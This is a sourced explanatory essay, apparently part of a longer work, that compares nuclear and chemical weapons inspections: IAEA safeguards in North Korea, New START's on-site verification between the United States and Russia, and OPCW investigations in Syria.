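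On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces North Korea's statement. North Korea argued that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts by the United States", which would demand "one military site today and another tomorrow". It also objected to military exercises the United States was holding with South Korea, and complained that nobody had inspected American bases there.

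The fear of espionage was plausible, given what later emerged about UNSCOM. As in Iraq, refusal alone would have been weak evidence of concealment. But the IAEA's doubts had begun with material North Korea itself supplied, and samples from the two sites might have resolved them.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council called on it to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, days before it would have taken effect, and then claimed a unique status under which it had to allow only enough inspection to preserve "continuity of safeguards". In August, according to the United Nations, it delayed the inspectors' visas and then announced that they could only replace the tapes and batteries in their surveillance equipment. Cameras stopped recording for some periods, and inspectors later found broken seals. Reprocessing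 leaves traces, so inspectors could partly fill this gap when they got back into the reprocessing plant in March 1994. Their samples and radiation measurements gave no sign that the plant had recently processed fuel.

### The fuel rods of 1994

The reactor's fuel, about 7,700 rods, was another record of the past. North Korea said that nearly all of the rods had been there since 1986. But the reactor had shut down in 1989 for between 70 and 100 days, according to American officials. Albright calculated that North Korea could have removed 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel in that time, containing 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium.

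To find out, the IAEA wanted to set aside a few hundred rods during the next refuelling and measure their irradiation later. It had to know each rod's position, because rods at the centre of the core receive several times as much irradiation as those near the edge. The measurements could then help show whether the fuel had been in the reactor for eight years or only since 1989.

On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that it had already begun unloading the reactor's fuel. It had earlier said the work would take two months, but with a second machine and round-the-clock shifts it removed almost all the fuel in less than one. The inspectors could watch the later stages but could not select rods for measurement. The Security Council urged North Korea to preserve the possibility of measurement, and the IAEA proposed three ways to do so. North Korea instead offered samples from the storage pond,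 where nobody could tell which part of the core a rod had come from. North Korea had destroyed much of the evidence's value while inspectors were present, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) called the loss irreversible.

The United States sought UN sanctions, but China and Japan opposed them. The IAEA's Board suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea left the agency in response. Its safeguards agreement remained in force. Former US President Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang, and North Korea agreed to freeze its programme during negotiations.

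### What the Agreed Framework postponed

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. Alvarez (2020), who helped secure the spent fuel, recalls that North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production and eventually dismantle its existing facilities in return for fuel oil, economic cooperation and two modern reactors. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon and put some 8,000 spent fuel rods under surveillance. Albright estimated that the rods contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 8, enough for four or five weapons. The freeze also stopped work on two larger reactors. He calculated that if those two had started up in 1997 and 1998, the three reactors could have produced about 1,700 kilograms of plutonium by 2010.

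In exchange for this control over future production, the United States let North Korea put off questions about the past. According to the clause quoted in *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013), North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement, or let the IAEA verify its 1992 declaration, until just "before delivery of key nuclear components" for the new reactors.

The delay left the evidence open to tampering. In 1998 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that North Korea would not let the IAEA monitor the liquid waste tanks at the reprocessing plant to make sure that nobody removed or altered the waste. North Korea answered that the waste concerned its past declaration, which it did not yet have to settle. This reading had some basis in the deal's text, but a deal that delays an inspection for years ought to protect the evidence inspectors will eventually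 need.

The inspectors at Yongbyon also had little chance of detecting work on uranium enrichment elsewhere. Enrichment, the other route to a bomb, uses linked groups of centrifuges, called cascades, to concentrate the isotope of uranium that weapons need. American teams visited underground sites they suspected of nuclear work, according to the Arms Control Association, but those were one-off visits.

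### The expulsions of 2002 and 2009

In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and in November the United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea disputed the accusation, blamed Washington for breaking the agreement and said it had to restart the reactor for electricity. In December it disabled the seals and cameras at Yongbyon, as the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) records. The inspectors left on 31 December, and in January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

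The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2007) states that from then on the agency could draw no conclusions about the country's nuclear activities. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* warned in 2003 that even a new freeze might not restore the situation of late 2002, because outsiders didn't know exactly what North Korea had done in the inspectors' absence. The IAEA later lost continuity of knowledge in Iran as well.

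Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown, under an agreement among six countries. In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch as a breach of its resolutions. North Korea said it had launched a satellite, as any state was entitled to do, and responded by leaving the talks and expelling the inspectors, who have not returned since.

### What outsiders have learned since 2009

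The IAEA now relies on satellite images and open sources, including photographs from North Korean state media. Its report of 28 August 2026 identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. State media had published pictures of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, visiting an enrichment hall in June, and the IAEA compared them with satellite images taken during the building's construction. The photographs showed centrifuges on two floors, and the IAEA judged that the building could hold up to 28 cascades. The identification looks sound, but it depended on pictures North Korea chose to release.

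The same report found indications that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had begun enriching uranium in January. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) summarises its other findings, including that both reactors and the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon were still operating, that there were signs of expanded uranium mining at Pyongsan, and that a test site remained ready for use. The IAEA still lacked the information to judge whether the newer reactor was safe.

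In November, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said that an extension to Yongbyon's original enrichment plant had been "externally complete" since late October. His statement confirmed upgrades that journalists had found in September, according to *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026). Outsiders can therefore spot new construction at a known site within weeks, but they have more trouble working out how many sites exist. *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists Yongbyon, Kangson and a suspected plant at Kusong. But a South Korean minister said in 2025 that four enrichment facilities were running, according to *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (The Straits Times, 2026).

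Nuclear tests are much harder to conceal. Seismometers around the world recorded all six of North Korea's underground tests between 2006 and 2017. Seismologists can locate an explosion from the times its waves arrive at different stations, and they can usually distinguish it from an earthquake by the pattern of the waves. They can also estimate its yield, although the estimate depends on the depth of the explosion and the surrounding rock. But they cannot tell from a seismic record how much plutonium or uranium was in the device, or how many more devices the country has.

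### How much material, and how many weapons

Even for one known reactor, the amount of plutonium is uncertain. Albright gives a simple formula for a year's production of weapons-grade plutonium in this type of reactor:

plutonium in kilograms = P × C × 365 × 0.0009

P is the reactor's heat output in megawatts, and C is its output over the year as a fraction of what it could produce at full power. With P at 25 megawatts, the reactor makes about 6.6 kilograms of plutonium a year if C is 80 percent and about 5 if C is 60 percent. American intelligence agencies did not know the reactor's precise power in the early years. Albright estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms before inspections began, compared with the 100 grams it declared.

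Official estimates became firmer for a time without any new access. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Agreed Framework*, American intelligence asserted in late 2001 and 2002 that North Korea already had one or two weapons, but in January 2003 the CIA went back to saying that the country probably had enough plutonium to make them.

North Korea later declared a stock of about 30 kilograms of separated plutonium, according to *North Korea's Plutonium Declaration* (Albright, Brannan and Shire, 2008). Albright and his colleagues thought the figure was at the low end of what was plausible and did not cover everything the country had produced. North Korea also said it had used only 2 kilograms in its 2006 test, whereas Albright's institute estimated 5, according to Global Security Newswire. The difference greatly affects weapon counts, because 30 kilograms would be enough for 15 weapons at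 2 kilograms each but only six at 5.

Inspectors could still narrow the range of plutonium estimates if North Korea let them in. The reactor's graphite has been in place throughout its life, and neutrons gradually change the ratios of boron and titanium isotopes in it. By measuring those ratios at many points, inspectors could calculate how much plutonium the reactor has produced in total. They could also look for buried waste with neutrino detectors, because neutrinos pass easily through earth and concrete. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) estimates that a one-ton detector 25 metres away could find the waste from a full reactor core in one to two years. At 100 metres, with the reactor running nearby, the same detector would need 50 to 200 years.

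Enriched uranium adds to the uncertainty because outsiders can't see how many centrifuges are running or how well they work. In April 2026 Grossi put North Korea's arsenal at "a few dozen warheads", according to Euronews (2026).

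## New START, 2011–2026: mutual inspection between the United States and Russia

New START capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia and let each country inspect the other's. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Russian inspectors visited bases in the United States several times a year for most of the 2010s, whereas North Korea had complained, when it refused a special inspection in 1993, that nobody had inspected American bases in South Korea. No international agency took part in New START, and the two governments handled disputes in a joint body called the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

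### What the treaty counted

From February 2018 each side could have at most 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, with at most 1,550 warheads counted for them. A third limit allowed at most 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, the third limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of launchers that it could quickly bring into service.

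The 1991 START treaty had assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, even if a particular missile carried fewer. The last START data, from July 2009, listed over 5,900 deployed U.S. warheads when the Pentagon put the number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START instead counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. But each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, because neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day.

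The new rule was more accurate, but it made each side more dependent on the other's cooperation. According to the Arms Control Association, satellites had made on-site inspection less essential for some kinds of limits in the 1960s, and arms negotiators in the following decade did without it. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine in port, but it can't show how many reentry vehicles are under a missile's nose cone, so an inspector has to check that number on site.

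### How the checks fitted together

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes a verifiable treaty as an "interlocking web" of provisions that deter cheating, make it more expensive, or expose it sooner. In New START, these provisions began with a shared database. Twice a year each side declared its totals, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base.

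Notifications kept the database current between those declarations. If a missile left its launcher, even for maintenance, the owner had five days to report the change. It also had to give 48 hours' warning before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so the other side knew when to watch the gate by satellite. The two countries exchanged 1,800 notifications in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

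Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, which its owner applied and could not change. The owner had to repeat a missile's identifier on its canister and on or near its launcher. Inspectors could compare the identifiers with the database. An identifier missing from the database would reveal an undeclared missile, and one in the wrong place would suggest that the owner had failed to report a move. These checks did little to expose a missile that never went near a declared base, so each side still had to watch the other's factories and test ranges from above.

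The treaty therefore protected national technical means, the satellites and other sensors each country used to watch the other from outside. Article X barred each side from interfering with the other's systems or using concealment that impeded them, but it allowed weather shelters and ordinary cover at missile bases. The ban on concealment probably mattered more in practice, because hiding something from a satellite is much easier and less provocative than attacking one. Planting trees over a site to disguise it, as North Korea did at Yongbyon, would generally have broken this rule if the site was relevant to the treaty's limits.

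Each country could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten of these, called Type One, were for bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The other eight, called Type Two, were mainly for missiles and bombers that were not deployed, or that the owner said it had eliminated or converted.

### Counting the warheads on one missile

For a Type One inspection of a missile in a silo, the inspecting country had to give at least 32 hours' notice before its team landed. The host had already approved the type of aircraft and issued it a standing clearance number, and then had to approve the flight plan in time for the team to arrive on schedule. At the airport, the host could examine the inspectors' equipment and impound anything that might serve a purpose other than inspection. Most of these rules come from the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, which is detailed enough to specify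 the number of torches a team could bring (ten).

The team leader then had up to four hours after landing to name the base, and the host had to freeze it within another hour. No missile could leave, nor could any container or closed vehicle big enough to hold one. Crews could not open closed silos or start adding or removing reentry vehicles. The freeze was designed to prevent the kind of delay seen in Iraq, where people had moved files and burned documents while UN inspectors waited outside.

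The inspectors chose a missile to examine only after the host had declared how many reentry vehicles were on each deployed missile at the base, so a host that lied about any missile risked having to open it. The inspections deterred large-scale cheating much better than they deterred adding a few extra warheads. If a country understated the load on one missile in ten, and inspectors picked ten missiles at random over a year, their chance of finding at least one false declaration would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If it lied about one missile in a hundred, the chance would fall to about 10 percent.

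To confirm that they were at the right silo, inspectors used satellite navigation receivers supplied by the host. They had tested the receivers at known points near the airport and then sealed them in a case. A reading could be off by up to 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or roughly 370 metres from north to south.

Inspectors watched the silo open and kept its upper edge in view while the crew removed the missile's front section. If the host took the front section to a separate building, the inspectors followed the vehicle carrying it. They searched the room for other reentry vehicles, then guarded or sealed the exits while the host's technicians worked unseen inside. The technicians could cover each reentry vehicle, as long as inspectors could still count the reentry vehicles. Inspectors could measure a rigid cover before the technicians fitted it, presumably to rule out one large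 enough to hide two warheads.

Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the front section from a spot the escort chose, no more than five metres away. The host passed the main test if the number of covered cones matched the declaration.

Missiles may also carry decoys or ballast, which did not count toward the limit. The host had to satisfy the inspectors that such an object was not nuclear, and could choose to use a neutron detector to do so, since the plutonium in a warhead constantly emits neutrons. The escort first took two readings of background radiation at least 50 metres away. The two sides calculated a threshold from their average, B:

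threshold = B + 4√B

With a background of 100 counts, the threshold is 140. Random variation is usually about the square root of the background count, here 10, so a harmless object would rarely exceed the threshold by chance. If the object's average reading was at or below the threshold, both sides accepted that it was not nuclear. If it was higher, the inspectors recorded that in their report, but they had no right under the annex to take the object apart.

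The escort also took any photographs, using the host's camera, after agreeing on the angle with the inspectors. Unresolved questions went into the inspection report, and the governments could raise them in the Commission. Each side could also add a statement to the report about the other's conduct.

The procedure showed whether a particular missile carried the declared number of reentry vehicles without revealing the warheads' design, materials or exact shape. The host did not have to prove that there was a nuclear weapon under each cover, because a reentry vehicle with a conventional warhead counted the same as one with a nuclear warhead.

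### Why each side let the other in

Each country was both host and inspector under the same rules. If either had insisted on thicker covers or shorter viewing times for its own missiles, its inspectors would have had to accept the same conditions abroad. A country that refused entry also risked losing its own visits. Iraq and North Korea had no such visits to lose, so other governments had to use other incentives or threats.

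Reciprocity worked well at first. In the treaty's first year, each country used all 18 of its inspections. The United States also showed Russian officials its B-2A stealth bomber and held an exhibition to show that its B-1B bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons.

But the inspections did not settle arguments about what inspectors had seen. When both countries announced in 2018 that they had met the limits, Russia complained that the United States had done so partly by excluding 56 Trident II submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers that it classed as converted. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), a Russian state media account, says Moscow considered the United States 101 launchers and bombers over the limit. The treaty let Russian inspectors look inside a converted launcher, but the two governments could still disagree about whether the conversion was good enough.

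### From the pandemic to expiry

In 2020, the two countries agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19. In February 2021, with the pause still in effect, they extended the treaty for five years.

In August 2022 Russia announced that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspection. The United States, the European Union and others had shut their airspace to Russian aircraft after Russia invaded Ukraine that February. Russia said the airspace bans prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States, and that they also had trouble getting transit visas. It argued that American inspectors faced no comparable obstacles, so resuming inspections would give the United States an unfair advantage.

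The complaint had some substance. New START obliged the United States to clear Russian inspection flights, but it couldn't oblige European governments, which were not parties to the treaty, to let those flights cross their territory. The United States replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. The Commission was the obvious place to sort out routes and visas, but Russia called off a meeting due to take place in Egypt that November. According to the Arms Control Association, Moscow first said it had only postponed the meeting, then refused to reschedule it because of American rhetoric and actions over the war in Ukraine. By then travel was clearly not the main difficulty, though it may have been a real one.

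On 31 January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance. Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending the treaty, and formal notice followed a week later. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin's conditions for resuming were an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of Britain and France in arms control talks. Neither condition concerned inspectors' travel. Putin did promise to keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

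The United States called the suspension legally invalid and proposed an emergency meeting of the Commission, which Russia rejected. It then responded by withholding its own data update from March and ending its notifications on 1 June, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). It also barred Russian inspectors from American bases, according to NTI, a Washington non-profit group that works on nuclear risks. It did this by revoking the inspectors' visas and their aircraft's standing clearance numbers, which turned the travel arrangements that Russia had complained about into a penalty.

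The penalty did not bring Russia back. Threatening to close one's own bases deters a host from refusing inspections only if the host values visiting those bases more than what it expects to gain by refusing. Russia was now trying to use inspections as leverage over a war, and it had already learned to do without access to American bases, having visited none for more than three years.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's limits for a year after it expired. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, describes reports that officials meeting in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month understanding. Russia's presidential spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Two days after the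 expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, referred to a reported "handshake deal" and saw little agreement on what a later treaty might contain. On 11 February Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

None of these offers restored inspections. The Trump administration wanted a new agreement that would cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal, but China declined to join disarmament talks at that stage. Mast (2026), who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had already argued in a January letter to the secretary of state that New START no longer advanced meaningful arms control with Russia. On 5 August, six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source as saying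 that the two countries were holding no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

### What each side could see from outside

There were no inspections in 2024, and Russia provided no data or notifications. The U.S. compliance report on that year is the best public evidence of what the United States could still establish without them. The State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. But it judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so even a minor change could have put it over.

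The details behind this judgement are in a classified annex, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence was. The finding is still fairly credible because playing down the danger didn't serve an obvious American interest. The same report accused Russia of violating the treaty in several ways but concluded that the violations did not threaten US national security.

A large increase would probably be visible because crews would have to open many silos and bring many submarines into port for loading. A few extra warheads on missiles already in service would be much harder to notice. Inspectors could have counted the reentry vehicles on up to ten missiles a year, and the declarations gave analysts a starting figure for each base. Notifications had also helped analysts follow smaller changes, such as when a submarine went into long-term maintenance and its missiles were removed, taking their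 warheads out of the count. Without the notifications, the United States had to infer such changes from an increasingly old baseline. The State Department acknowledged that renewed inspections and data would still have left some uncertainty about Russia's exact total.

Both countries also stopped exchanging telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. The treaty had allowed each country to share data from up to five launches a year, but the two had to agree on the number in the Commission, which no longer met.

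Russia published no comparable assessment of American forces. It probably had an easier task in some respects because the United States discloses more. Even while Washington was withholding notifications, it publicly reported that it had eliminated six Minuteman III missiles and eight Trident II first stages in 2024. But Russia could no longer inspect the converted submarine launchers and bombers whose status it disputed, and satellite images would show little of any changes inside a launch tube.

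The uncertainty has mattered more since the treaty expired, because both countries have spare warheads they could put on existing missiles. The day after the expiry, a senior American official said the president could order the use of this reserve. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, told senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began adding warheads. Each side would have to judge the other's progress mainly from outside, and New START's ban on concealment no longer applies.

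## Syria since 2013: chemical weapons inspectors and promises of safe passage

In Syria's civil war, investigators of chemical attacks often had to travel from government-held territory into territory held by the government's enemies. New START inspectors, by contrast, dealt with one government at a time and could reach missile bases without passing through a war zone.

Most of these investigators worked for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency in The Hague that implements the global treaty banning chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty in September 2013 to ward off air strikes after a chemical attack outside Damascus, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria then had to declare its chemical weapons and let the OPCW verify their destruction. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a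 Fact-Finding Mission to investigate reports that chlorine was being used as a weapon.

The Syrian government agreed to the mission and gave safety assurances for the areas it controlled. But most of the reported chlorine attacks had taken place in parts of Hama, Idlib and the countryside around Damascus that the government admitted it did not effectively control. The mission had to make its own arrangements there with armed groups, each with its own commanders. Later in the war, inspectors also needed the cooperation of military police from Russia, an ally of President Bashar al-Assad.

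### Ghouta, August 2013

The first of the three journeys took place before Syria joined the treaty. The team worked for the United Nations and included experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. Syria had itself asked for an investigation in March 2013, after a rocket attack at Khan al-Asal that it blamed on "terrorist groups". France and Britain reported other incidents, and the UN insisted on considering every credible allegation. An advance team waited in Cyprus for five weeks, and the investigators did not reach Damascus until 18 August, according to the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013).

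Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs a short drive away. On 25 August the government agreed to let the team in, and the UN made separate arrangements with opposition forces. These agreements produced a ceasefire of five hours a day from 26 to 29 August. The UN also asked a prominent local opposition leader to take "custody" of the team, which meant looking after its security, controlling crowds and bringing it to the most important witnesses.

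On the first morning, a sniper who was never identified fired on the UN team's convoy. Pizzi and al-Masri (2013) reported at the time, in *UN team stalled after sniper fire in 'buffer zone'*, that the team went back to a government checkpoint. It reached the suburb of Moadamiyah that afternoon and worked there for two hours. Over the next visits, on 28 and 29 August, it had five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma.

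According to the team's report, which the United Nations (2013) released on 16 September, the inspectors took 30 samples from the ground, buildings and rocket parts, and blood from 34 survivors, in seven and a half hours. One laboratory found signs of sarin exposure in 31 of the blood samples and another found them in 29. The blood was especially important in Moadamiyah, where the laboratories found no sarin in the 13 environmental samples and related chemicals in only five, but at least 14 of the 15 blood samples tested positive.

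Inspectors could collect some evidence only at the site. In Ein Tarma, a rocket had stuck in soft earth and stayed undisturbed, so they could measure the direction it had come from, which nobody could have worked out from a fragment carried to another country.

Many people, however, had walked over the sites and moved fragments before the team arrived, and others arrived carrying suspected munitions while it was working. The report warned that potential evidence was "being moved and possibly manipulated". Local doctors had also chosen the group of 80 survivors from which the team picked 36 to examine. Tampering with the sites could have misled the inspectors about where a rocket landed, but it could hardly explain the traces of sarin in the blood of some 30 people.

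The report did not identify who had fired the rockets, because the team's task was only to establish whether chemical weapons had been used. The United States, Britain and France treated it as proof against Assad. Russia called it "one-sided", and a UN spokesman replied that the findings were "indisputable", according to The Moscow Times' *UN Says Chemical Arms Report on Syria Attack 'Indisputable'* (2013).

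### The road to Kafr Zita, May 2014

The OPCW's own mission reached Damascus on 3 May 2014. Syria's deputy foreign minister promised it all necessary support, particularly with security. The team first planned to visit Harasta, near the capital, but on 19 May it heard of a new chlorine attack at Kafr Zita, in Hama province, and decided to go there instead while the evidence was fresh.

The mission's summary report describes thorough preparations (OPCW, 2014). The team discussed roads with a Syrian general and held a conference call with the opposition figures responsible for security. It gave both sides a map of the whole route. The day before the visit, the government and the opposition each confirmed in writing that they would observe a ceasefire on 27 May.

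The mission had agreed the route with two major armed groups, which said they would make arrangements with some of the other commanders in the area. The OPCW therefore had only second-hand assurances from the smaller factions. Syrian officials had warned that arrangements with armed groups might not be reliable, although they had an interest in saying so. Sharing the map was also a risk. Both sides needed it to know where to hold their fire, but anyone who saw it would know where to plant a bomb.

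The convoy reached the last government checkpoint at 9:20 on 27 May, and four armoured vehicles went on. A government escort led them to the edge of the next town, pointed out the way and turned off. At 9:35, about a kilometre from the meeting point with the opposition escort, a bomb wrecked the lead vehicle and slightly injured its driver. The other vehicles picked up the occupants and turned back. Gunmen fired on one vehicle as it re-entered the town, then stopped the remaining two and detained members of the team. The opposition group that had arranged the visit intervened and got everyone released unharmed. By then the ceasefire was about to end, so the team returned to Damascus.

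Deutsch and Evans (2014) report in *Chemical Weapons Team In Syria Attacked But Safe* that the government accused rebels of abducting the inspectors. VICE News described a video in which a man said government forces had planted the bomb to stop the team from arriving. The OPCW did not assign blame in its report. The group that freed the inspectors evidently had some influence over the gunmen, so its assurance had some value but could not prevent the attack.

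The team lost evidence that it had little chance of replacing. Two doctors had agreed to hand over blood samples taken just after the attack, and residents said they had mostly intact munitions with gas cylinders inside. The government also lost an inspection it had asked for, because the team never reached a house in Kafr Zita where the government said there were barrels of chlorine.

Soil samples would have been particularly useful because the use of chlorine is hard to prove. The gas disperses quickly, and no established blood test can show that a person breathed it in. But chlorine that settles on the ground leaves chloride, a component of ordinary salt. The inspectors had planned to sample soil at the point of impact, upwind and downwind. If a munition had released chlorine, they expected to find the most chloride at the point of impact, less downwind and the least upwind.

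### Evidence that could leave Syria

Because the mission could not reach the villages, it asked witnesses to come to it. In August and September 2014 it interviewed 37 people from Kafr Zita, Talmenes and Al Tamanah, including doctors, nurses, rescuers and survivors, at a secret location outside Syria. Inspectors checked their identity papers, recorded the interviews, and sealed each person's videos and documents in a separate package.

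One witness brought environmental samples, but the mission refused them because they had no chain of custody, a documented record of everyone who has held a sample between its collection and the laboratory. Without that record, a laboratory can establish that a soil sample contains a chemical but not where the soil came from or whether someone added the chemical later.

The UN team had set a high standard for handling samples the year before. The Ghouta samples stayed with at least one inspector or under tamper-evident seals until the team handed them over at Rotterdam airport in front of Syrian representatives. OPCW staff then divided each sample between two laboratories and included clean samples and one spiked with a known chemical. Both laboratories found the added chemical and no trace of sarin in the clean samples, which makes contamination or a false alarm much less likely.

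The UN team applied the same rule to evidence from governments. Russia gave it a report of sarin in samples from Khan al-Asal, where Syria had accused the rebels of a chemical attack, and France gave it a similar report from Saraqib, where the government was suspected. The team relied on neither report because it could not verify who had handled the samples. However, team members observed the autopsy in Turkey of a woman who had been injured in the Saraqib attack and died on the way to a hospital there. Most of the organs sampled showed signs of sarin. Because custody of this evidence began with the body, the inspectors still depended on others to establish where she had been poisoned.

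The UN team also could not visit Khan al-Asal. It took blood from two survivors to authenticate, by DNA, older samples the government had collected, but the government could not produce those samples. The team instead compared interviews with records from five hospitals. It concluded that the cause was an organophosphorus poison, a family of chemicals that includes nerve agents and some pesticides, and found no other explanation for so many people falling ill at once. In Sheikh Maqsoud, a district of Aleppo, the team could obtain neither samples nor useful testimony and reached no conclusion.

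The OPCW mission had less evidence in 2014. Its witnesses' symptoms had cleared, overworked hospitals had kept few records, and some people could not remember which of several attacks a detail belonged to. Even so, the OPCW's third report (2014) concluded with a "high degree of confidence" that someone had used chlorine as a weapon in the three villages. The witnesses agreed closely on the gas, the symptoms and the damage, and their accounts fitted videos the mission had obtained separately.

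This evidence could be biased, because the same contacts who had arranged the failed visit helped to bring the witnesses, and because neighbours can easily influence each other's memories. Interviewing doctors from different villages reduces this risk but does not remove it. The testimony was probably good enough to establish that chlorine had been used, but it was less suitable for deciding who had used it, a question outside the mission's mandate. Armed groups were plausible suspects in general, since the OPCW later found that the Islamic State group had also used chemical weapons during the war.

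### Douma, April 2018

By 2018 inspectors could enter a suspected site without crossing a front line, but they then depended on the accused government and its ally, Russia. Rebels still controlled Douma, near Damascus, when reports emerged of a gas attack there on 7 April. The OPCW formed a team of nine inspectors on 9 April. The Jordan Times reported that government forces fully retook the town that week. UN security staff arranged the inspectors' entry with the Syrian authorities and the Russian military police.

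The inspectors had all reached Damascus by 15 April but did not enter Douma until the 21st. The mission's final report, issued the following March (OPCW 2019), attributes the delay to unexploded munitions and suspected "sleeper cells", fighters who had stayed behind in hiding. UN security officers had gone ahead to look at two sites. A crowd at the first made them withdraw, and at the second they came under gunfire and someone set off an explosive. The report dates the attack to 18 April and mentions two reported deaths. VOA's *UN Security Team Comes Under Fire in Douma, Syria* says the OPCW's director-general gave the date as the 17th, and cites a UN source who said none of the UN officers was hurt. Neither account names the attackers.

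The danger may have been real, but the delay left the sites under the control of Syrian and Russian forces for days, with no inspectors present. The buildings in Douma had no protection like the freeze that New START imposes on a missile base. The mission's account contains no proof that anyone removed or planted evidence in that time, but a host that wanted to do so would have had the opportunity, and the delay let each side question whatever the inspectors found.

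The OPCW mission in Douma took more than 100 samples from about seven sites, according to The New Arab's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma in 2018*. It also interviewed some witnesses who had been brought to Damascus. A second team had begun working at another location on 16 April. In March 2019 the OPCW reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine as a weapon. It found no evidence of a nerve agent, which some parties had alleged.

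### Objections to the Douma report

Russia rejected the finding and said that the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer rescue group, had staged the attack, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019). Much of the argument was about two gas cylinders. If they had fallen from an aircraft, the government was almost certainly responsible, because the rebels had no air force. Ian Henderson, an OPCW employee, wrote a draft engineering assessment suggesting that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. It leaked in 2019, and *OPCW chief speaks about the Douma leaked document* (2019) notes that the draft conflicted with the published report.

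Other critics objected to the mission's methods. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* complained that the mission considered no explanation other than a chemical attack and merged all the testimony into a single account without analysing the discrepancies. The note also questioned interviews held in October 2018, six months after the first ones, because the mission had not explained how it found those witnesses. Late interviews aren't suspicious in themselves, but the OPCW knew from 2014 that witnesses can confuse details over time. The complaint about merged testimony is more serious, because readers need to see where witnesses disagree to judge their reliability.

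The OPCW answered Syria's and Russia's objections in writing in May 2019. Its director-general, Fernando Arias, said that Henderson's assessment pointed towards who was responsible, which the mission had no mandate to decide. He said he had told Henderson to submit it to a new team that had that mandate. This explains why the report did not assign blame, but it does not establish how the cylinders got there.

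The new Investigation and Identification Team investigated the Douma attack from January 2021 to December 2022. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian government had carried out the attack (UN News, *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*). Two years of further investigation make the original finding more credible, although the investigators belonged to the organisation whose work was in dispute. The team was not a court, and it could not hold individuals criminally responsible or make a final finding that Syria had broken the treaty (OPCW, 2023).

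### What Syria had left out of its declaration

In 2013 Syria declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. It later amended its declaration several times, but the OPCW continued to regard it as incomplete. In 2019 Syria and the OPCW held more consultations under what SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, describes as a newly agreed "structured dialogue". The OPCW came to suspect about 100 further sites, but inspectors could not check many of them on the ground while the Assad government was still the host.

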